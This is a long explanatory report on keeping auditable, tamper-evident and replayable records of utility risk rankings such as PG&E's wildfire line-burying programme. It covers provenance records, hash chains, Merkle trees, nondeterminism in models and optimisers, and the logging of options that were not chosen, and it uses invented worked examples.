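The files alone don't show which of them produced which result. PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, provides a common way to record that. It describes history with entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing, such as a dataset or a score. An activity, such as a training run, uses some entities and produces others. An agent is a person, organisation or program responsible for an entity or an activity.

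If segment A were on PG&E's network, its score of 1.00 would be an entity that a summing run produced from the risks of A's equipment and pixels. One of those risks is a pole's, calculated by multiplying the pole's probability of failure, the probability that a failure starts a fire, and the consequence value of the pixel where the pole stands. A scoring run produced the probability of failure from a model file and the pole's row in the snapshot. A training run produced the model file from data on past failures. That data came from outage reports by field staff, which PG&E's analysts later reclassified by cause. The consequence value traces back through the value function to the enterprise risk department and through the fire simulations to Technosylva.

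A reviewer can trace a score back to the people responsible for each part of it. The utility can also trace an input to the scores that depend on it, so if Technosylva found a fault in one delivery of simulations, PG&E could list every segment whose score had used that delivery.

Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, make the general case for records of this kind. They describe accountability as working out which person or organisation owes an explanation and to whom. Research has concentrated on the algorithm, but decisions increasingly come from several systems run by different organisations and connected by data flows. Visibility usually ends when data crosses from one organisation to another. They therefore propose recording the whole pipeline, including a decision's inputs, the decision itself and its downstream effects, for the system's design as well as its daily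 operation. They add that such records can clear a company by showing that its staff took the right steps, which would be valuable to a utility facing a prudence review.

Their paper is a proposal, and they accept that provenance won't solve every accountability problem. Provenance suits utilities because many errors can enter before the model runs, in an outage report or a pole's recorded age. But a chain can show that the weight on deaths came from the enterprise risk department without showing why the department chose it. Later work tries to fill this gap. Cobbe and Singh, with Michelle Seng Ah Lee, argued for "reviewable" automated decisions. Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, describes this approach as record-keeping that covers the people and procedures around a model, whereas much other work explains only the model. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll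 similarly argues that traceability has to connect what a system did with the reasons people had for building it that way. For a utility, this means keeping the memo in which somebody chose the weights and linking it to them.

Records also have to be complete. In Moghaddam's design, a program keeps an AI-drafted statement out of the official record unless the statement has links to its evidence, the model version, the prompt and any human edits. Moghaddam supports the design with worked examples but has not tried it on a real caseload. The same check would transfer easily to a ranking, where the software could block publication of a list if any segment lacked a snapshot date or a fill rule.

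In *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022) built software that turns a system's ordinary logs into provenance records, and the records into sentences for the person affected. They tried it on credit card applications and school places. An engineer writes a template with blanks, and the program fills it in for each decision. In the best case, development took two hours per sentence, not counting the work of finding out what people need explained. Still, a utility would write its template for scoring a segment only once, and the program would fill it in 11,800 times.

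### A minimal record for one segment

The record below is for segment A. The segment, dates and version numbers are invented. The record is short because most entries point to a file used for the whole ranking.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Option | Segment A, 10 miles of overhead line, as named on 1 January 2027 |
| Purpose | List for the 2027 hardening programme, ranked on 15 January 2027 |
| Data snapshot | Grid and equipment data as recorded on 1 January 2027 |
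| Missing values | 40 of 250 pole ages, filled with the segment's average age |
| Derived variables | Stored values, and the version of the code that calculated them |
| Vendor data | Fire simulations delivered on 3 November 2026, vendor's version 7.2 |
| Model | Build 3.2, its library versions and the snapshot it was trained on |
| Weights and settings | Value function of June 2026, event models included, rule for short segments |
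| Components | 0.20 × 0.05 × 100 |
| Result | Total risk 1.00, or 0.100 per mile, below segment B at 0.135 |
| Uncertainty | Range around the score and the method behind it |
| Candidate set | Reference to the list of every option, including those removed |
| Human changes | Any move up or down the list, with name, date and reason |
| Responsible people | Names for the data, the model, the weights and the approval |

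The components take up almost no space, and an outsider can use them to check the multiplication by hand. Companies are probably most likely to skip the field for missing values, since the model runs without it. To check the whole list, a reviewer would have to rerun the model on the stored files and confirm that nobody had altered them.

### How much space it takes

A full record for a ranking of 11,800 segments takes little storage by a large company's standards. The estimate below assumes 8 bytes per value, two million 100-metre pixels, and 100 inputs for each pixel and each piece of equipment. It uses the monitor's count of 5.19 million pieces of equipment, which overstates the total because it includes transmission equipment.

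| Kept | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment data, eight yearly snapshots from 2016 to 2023 | 5.19 million × 100 × 8 bytes × 8 | 33 GB |
| Pixel data | 2 million × 100 × 8 bytes | 1.6 GB |
| Summaries of the vendor's fire simulations | 2 million × 571 days × 10 values × 8 bytes | 91 GB |
| Scores for each item and pixel | 7.19 million × 23 models × 3 values × 8 bytes | 4 GB |
| Scores for each segment | 11,800 × 23 models × 4 values × 8 bytes | 0.01 GB |
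| Total | | about 130 GB |

At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing this data costs about $31 a year, or less than $100 with three copies, while burying one mile of line costs millions. The price of storage is therefore a poor reason for not keeping the inputs to a planning model, although the staff time to organise the files will cost far more than the disks.

Models that run continuously need far more storage. PG&E has another model that predicts outages hour by hour for areas of 0.7 square kilometres, and it evaluated 270 billion data points to build it. At 8 bytes each, they take up about 2 terabytes, some 17 times the whole planning record. PG&E's territory of roughly 180,000 square kilometres has about 257,000 such areas. If the model runs four times a day and forecasts the next 100 hours, with 50 inputs for each area and hour, a year of inputs would come to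 about 15 terabytes. That is some 350 times what the planning model needs per year if a new version comes out every three years. Storing thirty years of inputs for this one model would cost over $100,000 a year at the same price, not counting the much larger weather forecasts that supply the wind and humidity.

A company has to choose which records to keep from its operational models, and the sensible choice depends on the decision the models support. PG&E turns on its fast safety settings when its fire index and the wind forecast reach certain levels. It could keep every input for the hours when the index and forecast reached or came close to those levels, and a summary for the rest. The hours that came close need full records because, after a fire, people will ask why the settings were off.

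### Where the record breaks

The most basic failure is incomplete data about equipment. PG&E puts items that it can't link to any protective device into a segment called "Unknown", which keeps their risk in the network total but leaves it out of the segment where they belong. While building version 4, the modellers also noticed that a notable share of the fuses that failed had not appeared on the company's map until the year they failed, so even a perfect snapshot from the year before would not show them.

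According to Filsinger Energy Partners, PG&E's independent safety monitor, the utility knew the installation date of 88 percent of its tracked equipment in 2025, but of only 73 percent of the primary overhead wires on its distribution lines and 60 percent of its transmission poles. The gap seems to be closing. KTVU's *Aging infrastructure, missing data, and backlog of repairs plague PG&E* says the monitor's spring 2023 report listed the age as unknown for 54 percent of primary conductors, though the two reports may not count exactly the same wires. Substation records are further behind. The monitor's *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026) says an internal PG&E review found that the company had no comprehensive register of substation equipment and that its risk models did not adequately account for protective relays. The percentages measure how often PG&E has a date,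 but not how often the date is right or whether PG&E could recover the date its model used in a particular month.

Gaps in the record also appear where people move data by hand. When the usual dataset ties a pole to four or more segments, PG&E's modellers check the connections in a map viewer and enter the right ones in their own lookup table. These edits change scores, because segments that share a pole split its risk equally. If the pole's risk is 0.04 and an analyst cuts the segments from four to two, the share of each remaining segment doubles from 0.01 to 0.02. The record should include the analyst's name, the date and the old entry. Spreadsheets, such as the one that held version 1 of the model, make edits harder to trace, since anyone can type over a cell. PG&E keeps the release data of its old versions for audits, and staff can open the results of versions 2 and 3 directly.

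When a vendor supplies the model, the contract is usually the obstacle to recording its inputs and version. A utility can store every simulation result it receives and still lack access to the vegetation maps or program code that produced them. Independent reviewers may not check these either. E3 (2022) left Technosylva's simulations outside the scope of its review of PG&E's model, even though it noted that consequence has a relatively large effect on the risk results. Singh and colleagues suggest that organisations write access to such records into their contracts. A utility has the most leverage to ask for this before it signs, and regulators could help by asking to see the clause.

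The last problem is data that staff or software overwrite in place. Inspectors of PG&E's transmission towers grade each part from 1 to 5, and version 2.0 of the transmission model used these grades to assess the equipment's condition. In early 2024 the company found 162 structures with a grade of 4 or 5, meaning heavy damage, but no matching repair order. In 151 cases the inspector had pressed the wrong button on a tablet. PG&E had those structures inspected again and corrected their grades to 2. But if the new grades replaced the old ones in the database, nobody can now tell how high version 2.0 ranked those structures, or whether the errors moved any of them ahead of a tower that really was damaged.

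## Checking the record afterwards: tamper evidence and replay

If staff can overwrite an inspection grade in a database, they can also overwrite a score, perhaps after a fire has made that score embarrassing. A reviewer therefore has to check whether anyone has changed a stored record since the day of the decision. The reviewer also needs to replay the decision, which means running the recorded model again on the recorded inputs to see whether it gives the recorded ranking.

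### Hashes and chains

A hash is a short number that a program calculates from a file of any size. The most common hash function, SHA-256, always produces 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one digit gives a completely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash, so a match is very strong evidence that two files are identical. At 500 megabytes a second, a computer could hash the 130 gigabytes of a full ranking record in under five minutes.

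A hash stored beside its file gives little protection, because anyone who can change the file can also change the hash. A hash chain makes this harder by using the previous record's hash to calculate the next one. In a toy version that can be checked by hand, each hash is the remainder when 10 times the previous hash, plus the number in the new record, is divided by 97. The first record uses 0 as its previous hash.

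Suppose the model ranked segment B above segment A, but the managers buried A anyway, and B later started a fire. Someone at the utility then changes A's score from 0.100 to 0.140 so that A appears to have ranked first.

| Record | Number in the record | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pole ages filled in on segment A | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2. Segment A's risk per mile, in thousandths | 100, changed to 140 | 15 | 55 |
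| 3. Segment B's risk per mile, in thousandths | 135 | 91 | 6 |
| 4. Projects on the approved list | 12 | 49 | 72 |

If the culprit changes only the score, a reviewer who recalculates the chain gets a hash of 55 for record 2, but the file has 15. Changing that hash to 55 doesn't hide the edit, because the 91 in record 3 was calculated from the 15. To make the chain consistent, the culprit has to recalculate every later hash, which changes the final hash from 49 to 72.

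The toy function has only 97 possible results, so raising A's score by exactly 97 would go unnoticed. The number of possible SHA-256 results is 78 digits long.

### Why the latest hash has to leave the utility

The rewritten chain that ends in 72 has no broken links, so only someone who noted down the 49 can tell that it is false, and that person has to be outside the utility. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a proposal for recording what AI agents do, argues that even a tamper-evident log can require people to trust the operator, if the operator also runs the log.

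Deleting the end of a chain is even easier than rewriting it. The log checker in *PerceptFence* (2026), a design for AI assistants that watch a user's screen, accepts a chain with its last entries missing, and even an empty one. In the example, records 1 to 3 still fit together after someone deletes record 4, which contains the approval. A reviewer who has the number 49 would notice both the deletion and the rewrite.

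*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) compares five ways of committing to a hash, including the operator's own signature, an independent timestamping service and a public blockchain. It finds the blockchain worth using when the parties haven't agreed beforehand on anyone neutral, and in its tests this cost only $2.30 per 100,000 events. A utility, its customers and its intervenors already have a neutral body in the state commission. Filing the 32-byte hash there on the day the managers approve a list would be enough, and a timestamping service could be used where a commission won't accept such filings. In the European Union, the law presumes the integrity of data covered by a qualified timestamp (*Mandato*, 2026).

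An intruder can still rewrite anything recorded since the last filing, so the timing of filings matters. For an annual capital plan, the utility could file a hash when it approves the list and another whenever somebody changes it.

### Checking one record out of thousands

An intervenor may want to check a single segment without receiving the other 11,799, some of which may be confidential. A chain is awkward for this because checking it means recalculating it from the start. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing each record separately, then combining the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left.

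With the same four records, the separate toy hashes are 40, 3, 38 and 12, the remainders of the four numbers after dividing by 97. To combine a pair, multiply the left hash by 10, add the right one and take the remainder again. The first pair gives 15, the second gives 4, and those two give a root of 57, which the utility files with the commission. To check segment B's record without seeing segment A's score, an intervenor needs that record, the neighbouring hash 12 and the other pair's hash 15. The record hashes to 38, which combines with 12 to give 4, and 15 combines with 4 to give 57, the filed root.

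Each check on a tree over 11,800 segments needs at most 14 such hashes, or 448 bytes. The utility should add a random number to each record before hashing it, because otherwise someone could work out a neighbour's score by trying all the likely values.

Bindschaedler and colleagues' design combines a chain, which fixes the order of events, with a Merkle tree for each batch. Each batch's published hash includes the previous batch's, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap.

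### What AuditWeave built and measured

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small Python library that records AI-assisted work in a hash chain. It records six kinds of event: a source, a retrieval of source material, a data transformation, a model's inference, a decision, and a person's sign-off. Each event links to the events it depended on. For segment A, the January snapshot of the grid would be a source, summing pixels into segments a transformation, the scoring an inference, and the published list a decision. A reviewer who starts from the decision gets everything behind it in reading order, along with the result of a check on the chain. PROV, the provenance standard, can describe the same links but has no tamper evidence of its own.

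Recording an event took 22.42 microseconds on one processor core, 93 times as long as adding an entry to an ordinary list. At that speed, recording one event for each of PG&E's 11,800 segments would take about a quarter of a second. Checking a chain of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds.

Nakrani also tampered with 2,000 newly built chains, editing an event in 500 of them and reordering, deleting or inserting events in the rest. The check caught every change. Nakrani points out that this result follows from how the chain is built, so the test mainly confirms that the program works as designed. Nakrani concedes that someone who controls the storage could recalculate the whole chain, as in the example that ends in 72. Filing hashes with an outside service is planned, but a utility that adopted the library today would have to arrange this itself, which is the easier part to add.

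A utility would also have to use one fixed format for its records. If a new database writes a score of 0.100 as 0.1, the hash changes although the score hasn't, and an honest utility appears to have tampered with its files. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this with an encoding that allows only one way to write each value. If records must survive several changes of database, the utility can also keep the original files.

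A company can use a hash chain and still erase personal data, such as a crew member's name, when rules require it. The design in *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what AI agents may do, erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their hashes, so the chain can still be verified.

### What an intact chain leaves open

A hash chain shows that nobody has altered a record since its hash went to an outsider, but not that the record was true when it was written. If the water company had put its wrong entry for the Mill Street main into a chain, the chain would have preserved the mistake.

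It also can't show what people left out. A planner could run the model three times with different rules for missing pole ages and record only the run that put a favoured project first. Bindschaedler and colleagues say their recorder doesn't guarantee completeness, because it protects only the events that reach it. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify "completeness and integrity" without trusting the operator. That is true for entries removed from the middle of a chain, but no calculation on the chain can find an entry that nobody wrote.

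A utility can make omissions harder by having the software open a numbered record before each run, when nobody knows the result. The activity log also helps, particularly if a different department keeps it. If the log lists three risk jobs and the trail has only one, a reviewer can ask about the other two.

### How close a replay has to come

A replay can reproduce the original scores to the last digit, only the order of the options, or only which options rank at the top. In the invented example below, the budget covers three segments. No score changes by more than 0.0002, yet the outcomes differ.

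| Segment | Original score | Replay 1 | Replay 2 | Replay 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.1813 | 0.1814 | 0.1811 | 0.1813 |
| D | 0.1812 | 0.1811 | 0.1813 | 0.1812 |
| E | 0.1352 | 0.1353 | 0.1353 | 0.1350 |
| F | 0.1351 | 0.1350 | 0.1350 | 0.1353 |
| Resulting order | C, D, E, F | C, D, E, F | D, C, E, F | C, D, F, E |

Replay 1 keeps the order, although the digits differ. Replay 2 swaps C and D, which doesn't change what gets funded. Replay 3 funds F instead of E.

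If a reviewer asks why one line got money and another didn't, the replay has to put the same projects above the budget cutoff. For a dispute about two particular lines, it has to rank those two in the same order as the original. Neither question requires the replay to match every digit, but an exact match is still worth aiming for, because a computer can then compare the hashes of the two lists and nobody has to argue about which differences are harmless.

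A lighter check uses the stored records without running the model. Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, tested a system that chooses among options under a set of rules and stores the options, their scores and the reasons for rejecting some of them. Chernov derived the same choice from the stored records alone in all ten decisions tested. That is a small sample, and the test didn't cover how the system scores its options. But a commission's staff could run a similar check on a utility in a spreadsheet, by sorting the stored scores, applying the stored rules and comparing the result with the published list. This would catch a list that somebody had rearranged by hand, but not a wrong score.

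### Why a replay comes out different

Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238 and rounds to 1,240. Real computers keep far more digits, but a risk model adds millions of values, often on several processor cores at once, and the order may depend on how the software divides the work.

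PG&E uses XGBoost for most of its equipment models. According to XGBoost's *Frequently Asked Questions*, results can differ slightly between runs because of summation order and parallel threads. A utility can avoid most of this variation by keeping the trained model file. The reviewer then has to repeat only the scoring, which is a much simpler calculation than training.

Random numbers cause larger differences. Many training methods use a random sample of the data at each step, chosen with random numbers that the program generates from a starting value called the seed. The same seed and software produce the same samples, but a reviewer who retrains the model without the seed gets a slightly different one. The seed takes almost no space to store, and a utility that doesn't save it can't recover it later.

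Optimisers add another difficulty, because they usually stop once they can show that no other set of projects would be better by more than a fixed tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1 percent, the program may return either a plan that removes 1.210 units of risk or one that removes 1.209, even if the two plans bury lines in different counties.

Grid operators face the same situation when they decide which power plants to run the next day. *Near-Optimal Solutions for Day-Ahead Unit Commitment* reports that operators often accept optimality gaps of 0.1 or 0.001 percent, and that the choice among near-optimal schedules is random. Sioshansi and Tignor, in *Do Centrally Committed Electricity Markets Provide Useful Price Signals?*, used a case based on New England's grid to show that schedules with almost the same total cost can give generators very different earnings. Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs,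 in *Near-Optimal Scheduling in Day-Ahead Markets*, object that the earlier studies all calculated prices in the same way, so the instability may be avoidable. A market can perhaps reduce the effect by changing its pricing rule, but a line-burying programme has no prices to adjust, so people beside a line that narrowly missed selection wait longer.

Gurobi, the maker of a widely used optimiser, says its software gives the same result when run on the same computer with the same version and inputs. Listing the projects in a different order or rounding a coefficient can change the answer. A time limit can also change it, because a busy computer gets less done in ten minutes. IBM gives a similar warning about time limits for its optimiser, CPLEX. The record should therefore include the order of the input rows and the optimality gap at which the program stopped. If that gap was larger than the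 difference between two plans, the program could have returned either one.

Software also changes over time. IBM lists the chip, the operating system and the compiler (which turns program code into machine instructions) among the things that can alter a result. The usual remedy is to store the model in a container, a package with the exact version of every library it uses, but a container doesn't preserve the chip. Ohio's coal contract took fourteen years to reach a final ruling, and few companies could find a working computer of the same model after that long. By then a reviewer can reasonably expect the same order, but getting identical digits would depend partly on luck.

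### Language models and the other users on the server

Language models can also make a replay differ from the original. A utility might use one to sort old outage reports by cause, and those causes affect which programme a risk counts towards. The same model can give different answers to the same question even at temperature zero, the setting that makes it always choose its most probable next token (a word or part of a word). *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 Thinking Machines article by Horace He, traces this mainly to changes in batch size, rather than to rounding combined with the unpredictable timing of parallel processors, which many engineers had blamed. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its sums, so the answer depends on how busy the server is.

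Thinking Machines, an AI company, sent one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", and the answers diverged further from there. The company rewrote the routines to add numbers in the same order for any batch size, and all 1,000 answers then came out the same. The rewritten routines are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the standard software and 42 seconds on the best version of the fix.

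LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced the same kind of fix for SGLang, a popular program for running language models. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the fix's overhead at about 34 percent. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, found that such rewritten routines can cut the number of requests a server handles by up to 74 percent. They instead kept the fast standard routines for most of the work, had the server read each prompt on its own, and filled every later batch up to one fixed size. This handled 15 to 324 percent more work than the rewritten routines, also with identical answers. Tests in *BlockLock* (2026) also reproduced the outputs exactly with a fixed batch shape.

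A setting labelled "deterministic" doesn't always make results reproducible, though. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the reproducible modes of SGLang and another such program, vLLM. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode reproduced every result. On Gemma 3 4B, both programs' modes failed in every kind of test, and vLLM's mode failed all 90 comparisons in which the server split a prompt into pieces of different sizes. Qin and colleagues then built a program whose design they could check by formal proof, and it passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. Guarantees like these still assume a fixed setup. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes of hardware, software version and number format from theirs.

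A utility that runs its own language model can use these methods. One that rents a model over the internet can't control other users' requests, so it should store each answer in full. A reviewer can then replay the ranking and every later step exactly, using the stored answers as inputs.

### When the vendor retires the model

Vendors of hosted language models regularly withdraw old versions and usually don't release the model files. OpenAI released text-davinci-003 in November 2022 and shut it down in January 2024, so a utility that used it for a plan in 2023 could not have repeated that step a year later. A vendor may also point a general model name to a newer version, so the same request reaches a different model. The exact dated version therefore belongs in the record, although recording it doesn't keep the model available.

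A utility can avoid this problem by using a model it can download. The model in the Feynman test has 235 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), which take up about 470 gigabytes at two bytes each. At two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping a copy costs under $10 a month. The hardware to run it is much more expensive, but the utility could rent that for the few days of a review.

If the utility prefers a hosted model, it could ask for a contract that keeps the model version available, or at least stored, for as long as a regulator may ask about the decision. I would not count on a vendor agreeing to do this for decades. Without that clause, a reviewer can check that the stored answer is the original, but not whether the model would give it again. The same is true of the fire simulations PG&E gets from Technosylva.

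### What a successful replay proves

A successful replay proves that the recorded inputs and model produce the recorded ranking. This rules out an invented ranking and any unrecorded step that would have changed the result. If the hashes match but the replay gives a very different ranking, something is most likely missing from the record, such as an analyst's correction in a spreadsheet.

The order may still be wrong. Replaying the water company's model would give Mill Street a score of 64 again, because the snapshot contains the same wrong pipe. Qin and colleagues make the same distinction between reproducible and correct results for language models, where a program can meet their definition of deterministic and still consistently give outputs that differ from what the model should produce.

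A replay also doesn't show that anyone used the model's ranking. In 2021 Orans and colleagues asked PG&E for a list showing how its new wildfire model had changed where the company planned its work. PG&E couldn't provide one, and it kept no formal before-and-after record of the model's effect on what its experts recommended or what it built. It described meetings between modellers and experts, and gave examples in which the model's results matched the places the experts already considered urgent. So an intervenor could not learn from even an exact replay of the 2021 model whether PG&E had chosen any project because of it.

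## Keeping the options that were not chosen

A reviewer who replays the model's ranking can confirm that it put segment B above segment A, but can't tell whether a third segment belonged above both and never reached the model. Checking that requires the candidate set, which lists every option available for ranking, including those that people or software later removed.

Suppose a third stretch of line, segment K, crosses a national forest. Its risk is 0.180 per mile, against 0.135 for B and 0.100 for A. A planner leaves it out in November because the federal permit could take four years. The list published in January ranks B first and A second, and every number on it is correct. But the list doesn't mention K, so the people who live beside it can't see that it was left out or why, and a reviewer has no reason to ask about it.

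Leaving K out can also change the order of A and B. Scoring methods that combine several goals often divide each value by the highest value in the set to put different units on one scale. In the invented example below, a segment's score is its risk divided by the highest risk in the set, plus the outage hours the work could prevent divided by the highest such figure in the set.

| Segment | Total risk | Outage hours prevented (thousands) | Score with K in the set | Score with K removed first |
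|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 40 | 1.00 + 0.20 = 1.20 | 1.00 + 0.67 = 1.67 |
| B | 0.81 | 60 | 0.81 + 0.30 = 1.11 | 0.81 + 1.00 = 1.81 |
| K | 0.54 | 200 | 0.54 + 1.00 = 1.54 | |

A ranks above B if the planner removes K after scoring but below B if the planner removes K before scoring, although neither line has changed. A plain score such as risk per mile doesn't have this problem, but a blended score does, so the record has to show when each option left the set as well as why.

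### Where options drop out

A utility has to define its projects before it can rank them. PG&E ranks whole circuit segments, so a dangerous mile inside a ten-mile segment is not a separate option. If one mile of A held half of A's risk, it would score 0.50 per mile, the highest in these examples, but it would never appear on the list. The definition also includes the measure to be taken. "Bury A" and "insulate A" are different options with different costs, and if the list contains only segment names, the company has already chosen between them.

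Screening rules remove options in bulk. PG&E's hardening planners, for example, leave out very short segments. Such a rule needs a default for missing data, which is easy to overlook. A rule that admits only lines inspected in the past five years drops a line with no inspection date, while a rule that excludes lines last inspected more than five years ago keeps it. Chernov ran into a similar problem with the Brain API prototype, which let an option through unless a rule forbade it. Cedar, a language for writing access rules, refuses everything that no rule permits, but under the prototype's default its rules would have let through whatever they didn't expressly forbid.

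The software should also test each option against all the rules, even after the option fails one. Otherwise the record may show only that K exceeded the cost limit, and a resident who proves the cost estimate was wrong won't know whether the permit rule would have removed K anyway.

Whether a project meets a cost limit depends on how the company defines the project and counts the miles. A limit of $30 million rules out burying all ten miles of A as one project at $4 million a mile, but allows two projects of five miles each. A buried line usually takes a longer route than the wire it replaces, and PG&E assumes 1.25 miles underground for each mile overhead. At that ratio, $3 million per buried mile is $3.75 million per overhead mile, so the same project would pass a limit of $3.5 million per mile if the company counted buried miles and fail if it counted overhead miles. In *Prepared Testimony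 of Eric Borden*, written for the consumer group The Utility Reform Network (TURN), Borden (2026) complains that PG&E almost never gives the cost per overhead mile, which is needed to compare burial with insulated wire.

Feasibility checks rely on people's judgement, and "not feasible" can mean solid rock, a landowner's refusal or a shortage of crews. Some of these obstacles go away. If the city cancels the roadworks that kept a water main off the company's list, the main should go back on, but that will happen only if someone recorded why it was left off and when to review the decision.

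| Where options drop out | What to log |
|---|---|
| Project definition | The rule for drawing project boundaries, and every measure considered for each project |
| Screening rules | The exact rule, its version, its author and the reason for it; how it treats missing data; every option it removed |
| Cost limits | The limit, the estimate, its date and its unit; any smaller version of the project that people considered |
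| Feasibility checks | The obstacle, the evidence for it, the name of the person who judged it and a date for another look |
| Optimiser | The goal, the constraints, the gap at which it stopped, and other plans that came close |

An outsider can test such a log by checking that the options ranked and the options removed add up to the number at the start. Suppose a utility begins with 11,800 segments. It removes 6,300 outside the fire-threat areas, 1,900 for being too short, 400 for cost and 150 as infeasible, which leaves 3,050. If the ranking contains only 3,020, then 30 segments are missing without a recorded reason. The log also takes little storage, since three measures for each of 11,800 segments, at a kilobyte per measure, come to about 35 megabytes.

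### One least-cost plan among many

An optimiser discards more options than any screening rule, usually without giving a reason for each. The clearest case is long-term resource planning, in which an electric utility decides which power plants, batteries and transmission lines to build over the next ten or twenty years. Its planning model returns only the cheapest plan it finds that meets forecast demand, keeps enough capacity in reserve and stays within limits such as an emissions cap. A completely different plan may cost only 1 percent more, and a forecast of fuel prices twenty years ahead can easily be wrong by far more than that.

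A method called modelling to generate alternatives finds some of these other plans. The planner first runs the model as usual, which gives the cheapest plan and its cost, C*. The planner then runs it again with a new goal, which is to differ from the first plan as much as possible without costing much more:

minimise w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

subject to cost(x) ≤ (1 + ε) × C*, and to all the original constraints

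Here x₁ is the amount of the first option in the new plan, such as megawatts of gas. x₂ is the amount of the second, and so on. The weight w on each option is the number of earlier plans that used it, so the sum measures similarity to those plans. The slack, ε, is the extra cost the planner will accept. The planner updates the weights after each run and repeats until a run produces nothing new.

In an invented example, a utility needs 100 megawatts. Gas costs $1.00 million per megawatt, batteries cost $1.05 million, and paying customers to cut their demand costs $1.08 million. The slack is 2 percent.

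| Plan | Gas (MW) | Batteries (MW) | Demand cuts (MW) | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 102 |
| 3 | 75 | 0 | 25 | 102 |

Plan 1 uses only gas, so in the second run gas has a weight of 1 and the other options have 0. The model replaces as much gas as it can with the extra $2 million. Replacing a megawatt of gas with batteries adds $0.05 million, so the model can replace 40 megawatts. In the third run gas has a weight of 2, because both plans used it, and batteries have a weight of 1. Replacing a megawatt of gas with demand cuts now lowers the weighted sum by 2, while replacing it with batteries lowers the sum by 1. Demand cuts add $0.08 million per megawatt, so the $2 million covers 25 megawatts and the sum falls from 200 to 150. With batteries it would fall only to 160.

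Plan 1 includes 100 megawatts of gas, but 40 of them are there because of a 2 percent difference in cost, and with a cost slack of 5 percent the model could drop gas altogether. A regulator who saw only plan 1 would think the utility needed all 100 megawatts.

Fabian Neumann and Tom Brown applied the method to a fully renewable European power system in *The near-optimal feasible space of a renewable power system model* (2021). A cost increase of only 0.5 percent allowed a wide range of investments. Even at 10 percent, every plan needed wind power, on land or at sea, along with some hydrogen storage and a stronger transmission network. This helps a regulator separate what the system needs from what the planners could have replaced.

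The same method works for choosing which lines to bury. The first run finds the projects that remove the most risk within the budget. The second finds the list that shares the fewest projects with the first while removing at least 99 percent as much risk. There is a strong case for funding a project that appears on every such list. If a project appears on only some of them, whether it was chosen depended on a decision between nearly equal lists, and the record should include who made that decision and why.

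The results depend on the slack and on how the planner measures similarity, so the log should include both settings. For example, a measure that only counts megawatts treats two gas plants in different counties as the same, although the location matters to people who live nearby. The method searches only among the options in the model, so it cannot restore one that a screening rule removed earlier.

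### TURN and PG&E's decision tree

PG&E's 2027 rate case includes a public dispute about how the company compares its options. PG&E asked for $932 million to bury 307 miles of line. To choose between burying a segment and some other measure, its planners follow what PG&E calls a decision tree, which is a set of rules for people to apply, unlike the trees that XGBoost builds from data.

The rules compare benefit-cost ratios, which require dollar values, but the wildfire model produces only relative scores. On 12 May 2026, PG&E witness James Ash explained how the company converts the scores to dollars, according to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) transcript, *Evidentiary Hearing* (2026). A separate company-wide model estimates the total value of wildfire risk. PG&E divides that total by the sum of all segments' risk points to get a value per point, then multiplies by each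 segment's points. If the total were $50 billion and the points added up to 500, each point would be worth $100 million, which would also be the value of segment A's risk, since its score is 1.00.

Halving the total would leave the ranking of segments unchanged, but it could change which measure a segment gets. The table below applies figures from Borden's testimony to segment A. Insulating a line costs about $0.93 million per overhead mile and burying it about $4 million. PG&E estimates that insulated wire removes 67 percent of the ignition risk and burying removes about 98 percent. Insulated wire combined with the fast safety settings and deliberate shutoffs removes 97 percent.

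| Measure for segment A | Cost ($ million) | Benefit ($ million) | Benefit ÷ cost | Benefit − cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulated wire | 9.3 | 67 | 7.2 | 57.7 |
| Burying | 40 | 98 | 2.5 | 58.0 |
| Insulated wire, fast settings and shutoffs | 9.3 | 97 | 10.4 | 87.7, less the harm from outages |

With only the first two rows, the choice depends on the measure used. Insulated wire has a far better benefit-cost ratio, but burying the line is very slightly ahead on benefit minus cost. If A's risk were worth $50 million, insulated wire would be better on both. With the third row, the choice depends instead on whether the extra outages would cost customers more than $29.7 million over the life of the line. They may well do so on some lines, but nobody would consider this without the third row.

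Borden argues that PG&E's tree is "biased" towards burying lines. PG&E had analysed, circuit by circuit, 473 miles that it might bury, and insulated wire had the better ratio on 308 of those miles. PG&E still chose to bury all or large parts of many of these circuits. TURN could make this argument only because PG&E had kept the ratios of the measures it rejected and had to hand them over when TURN asked.

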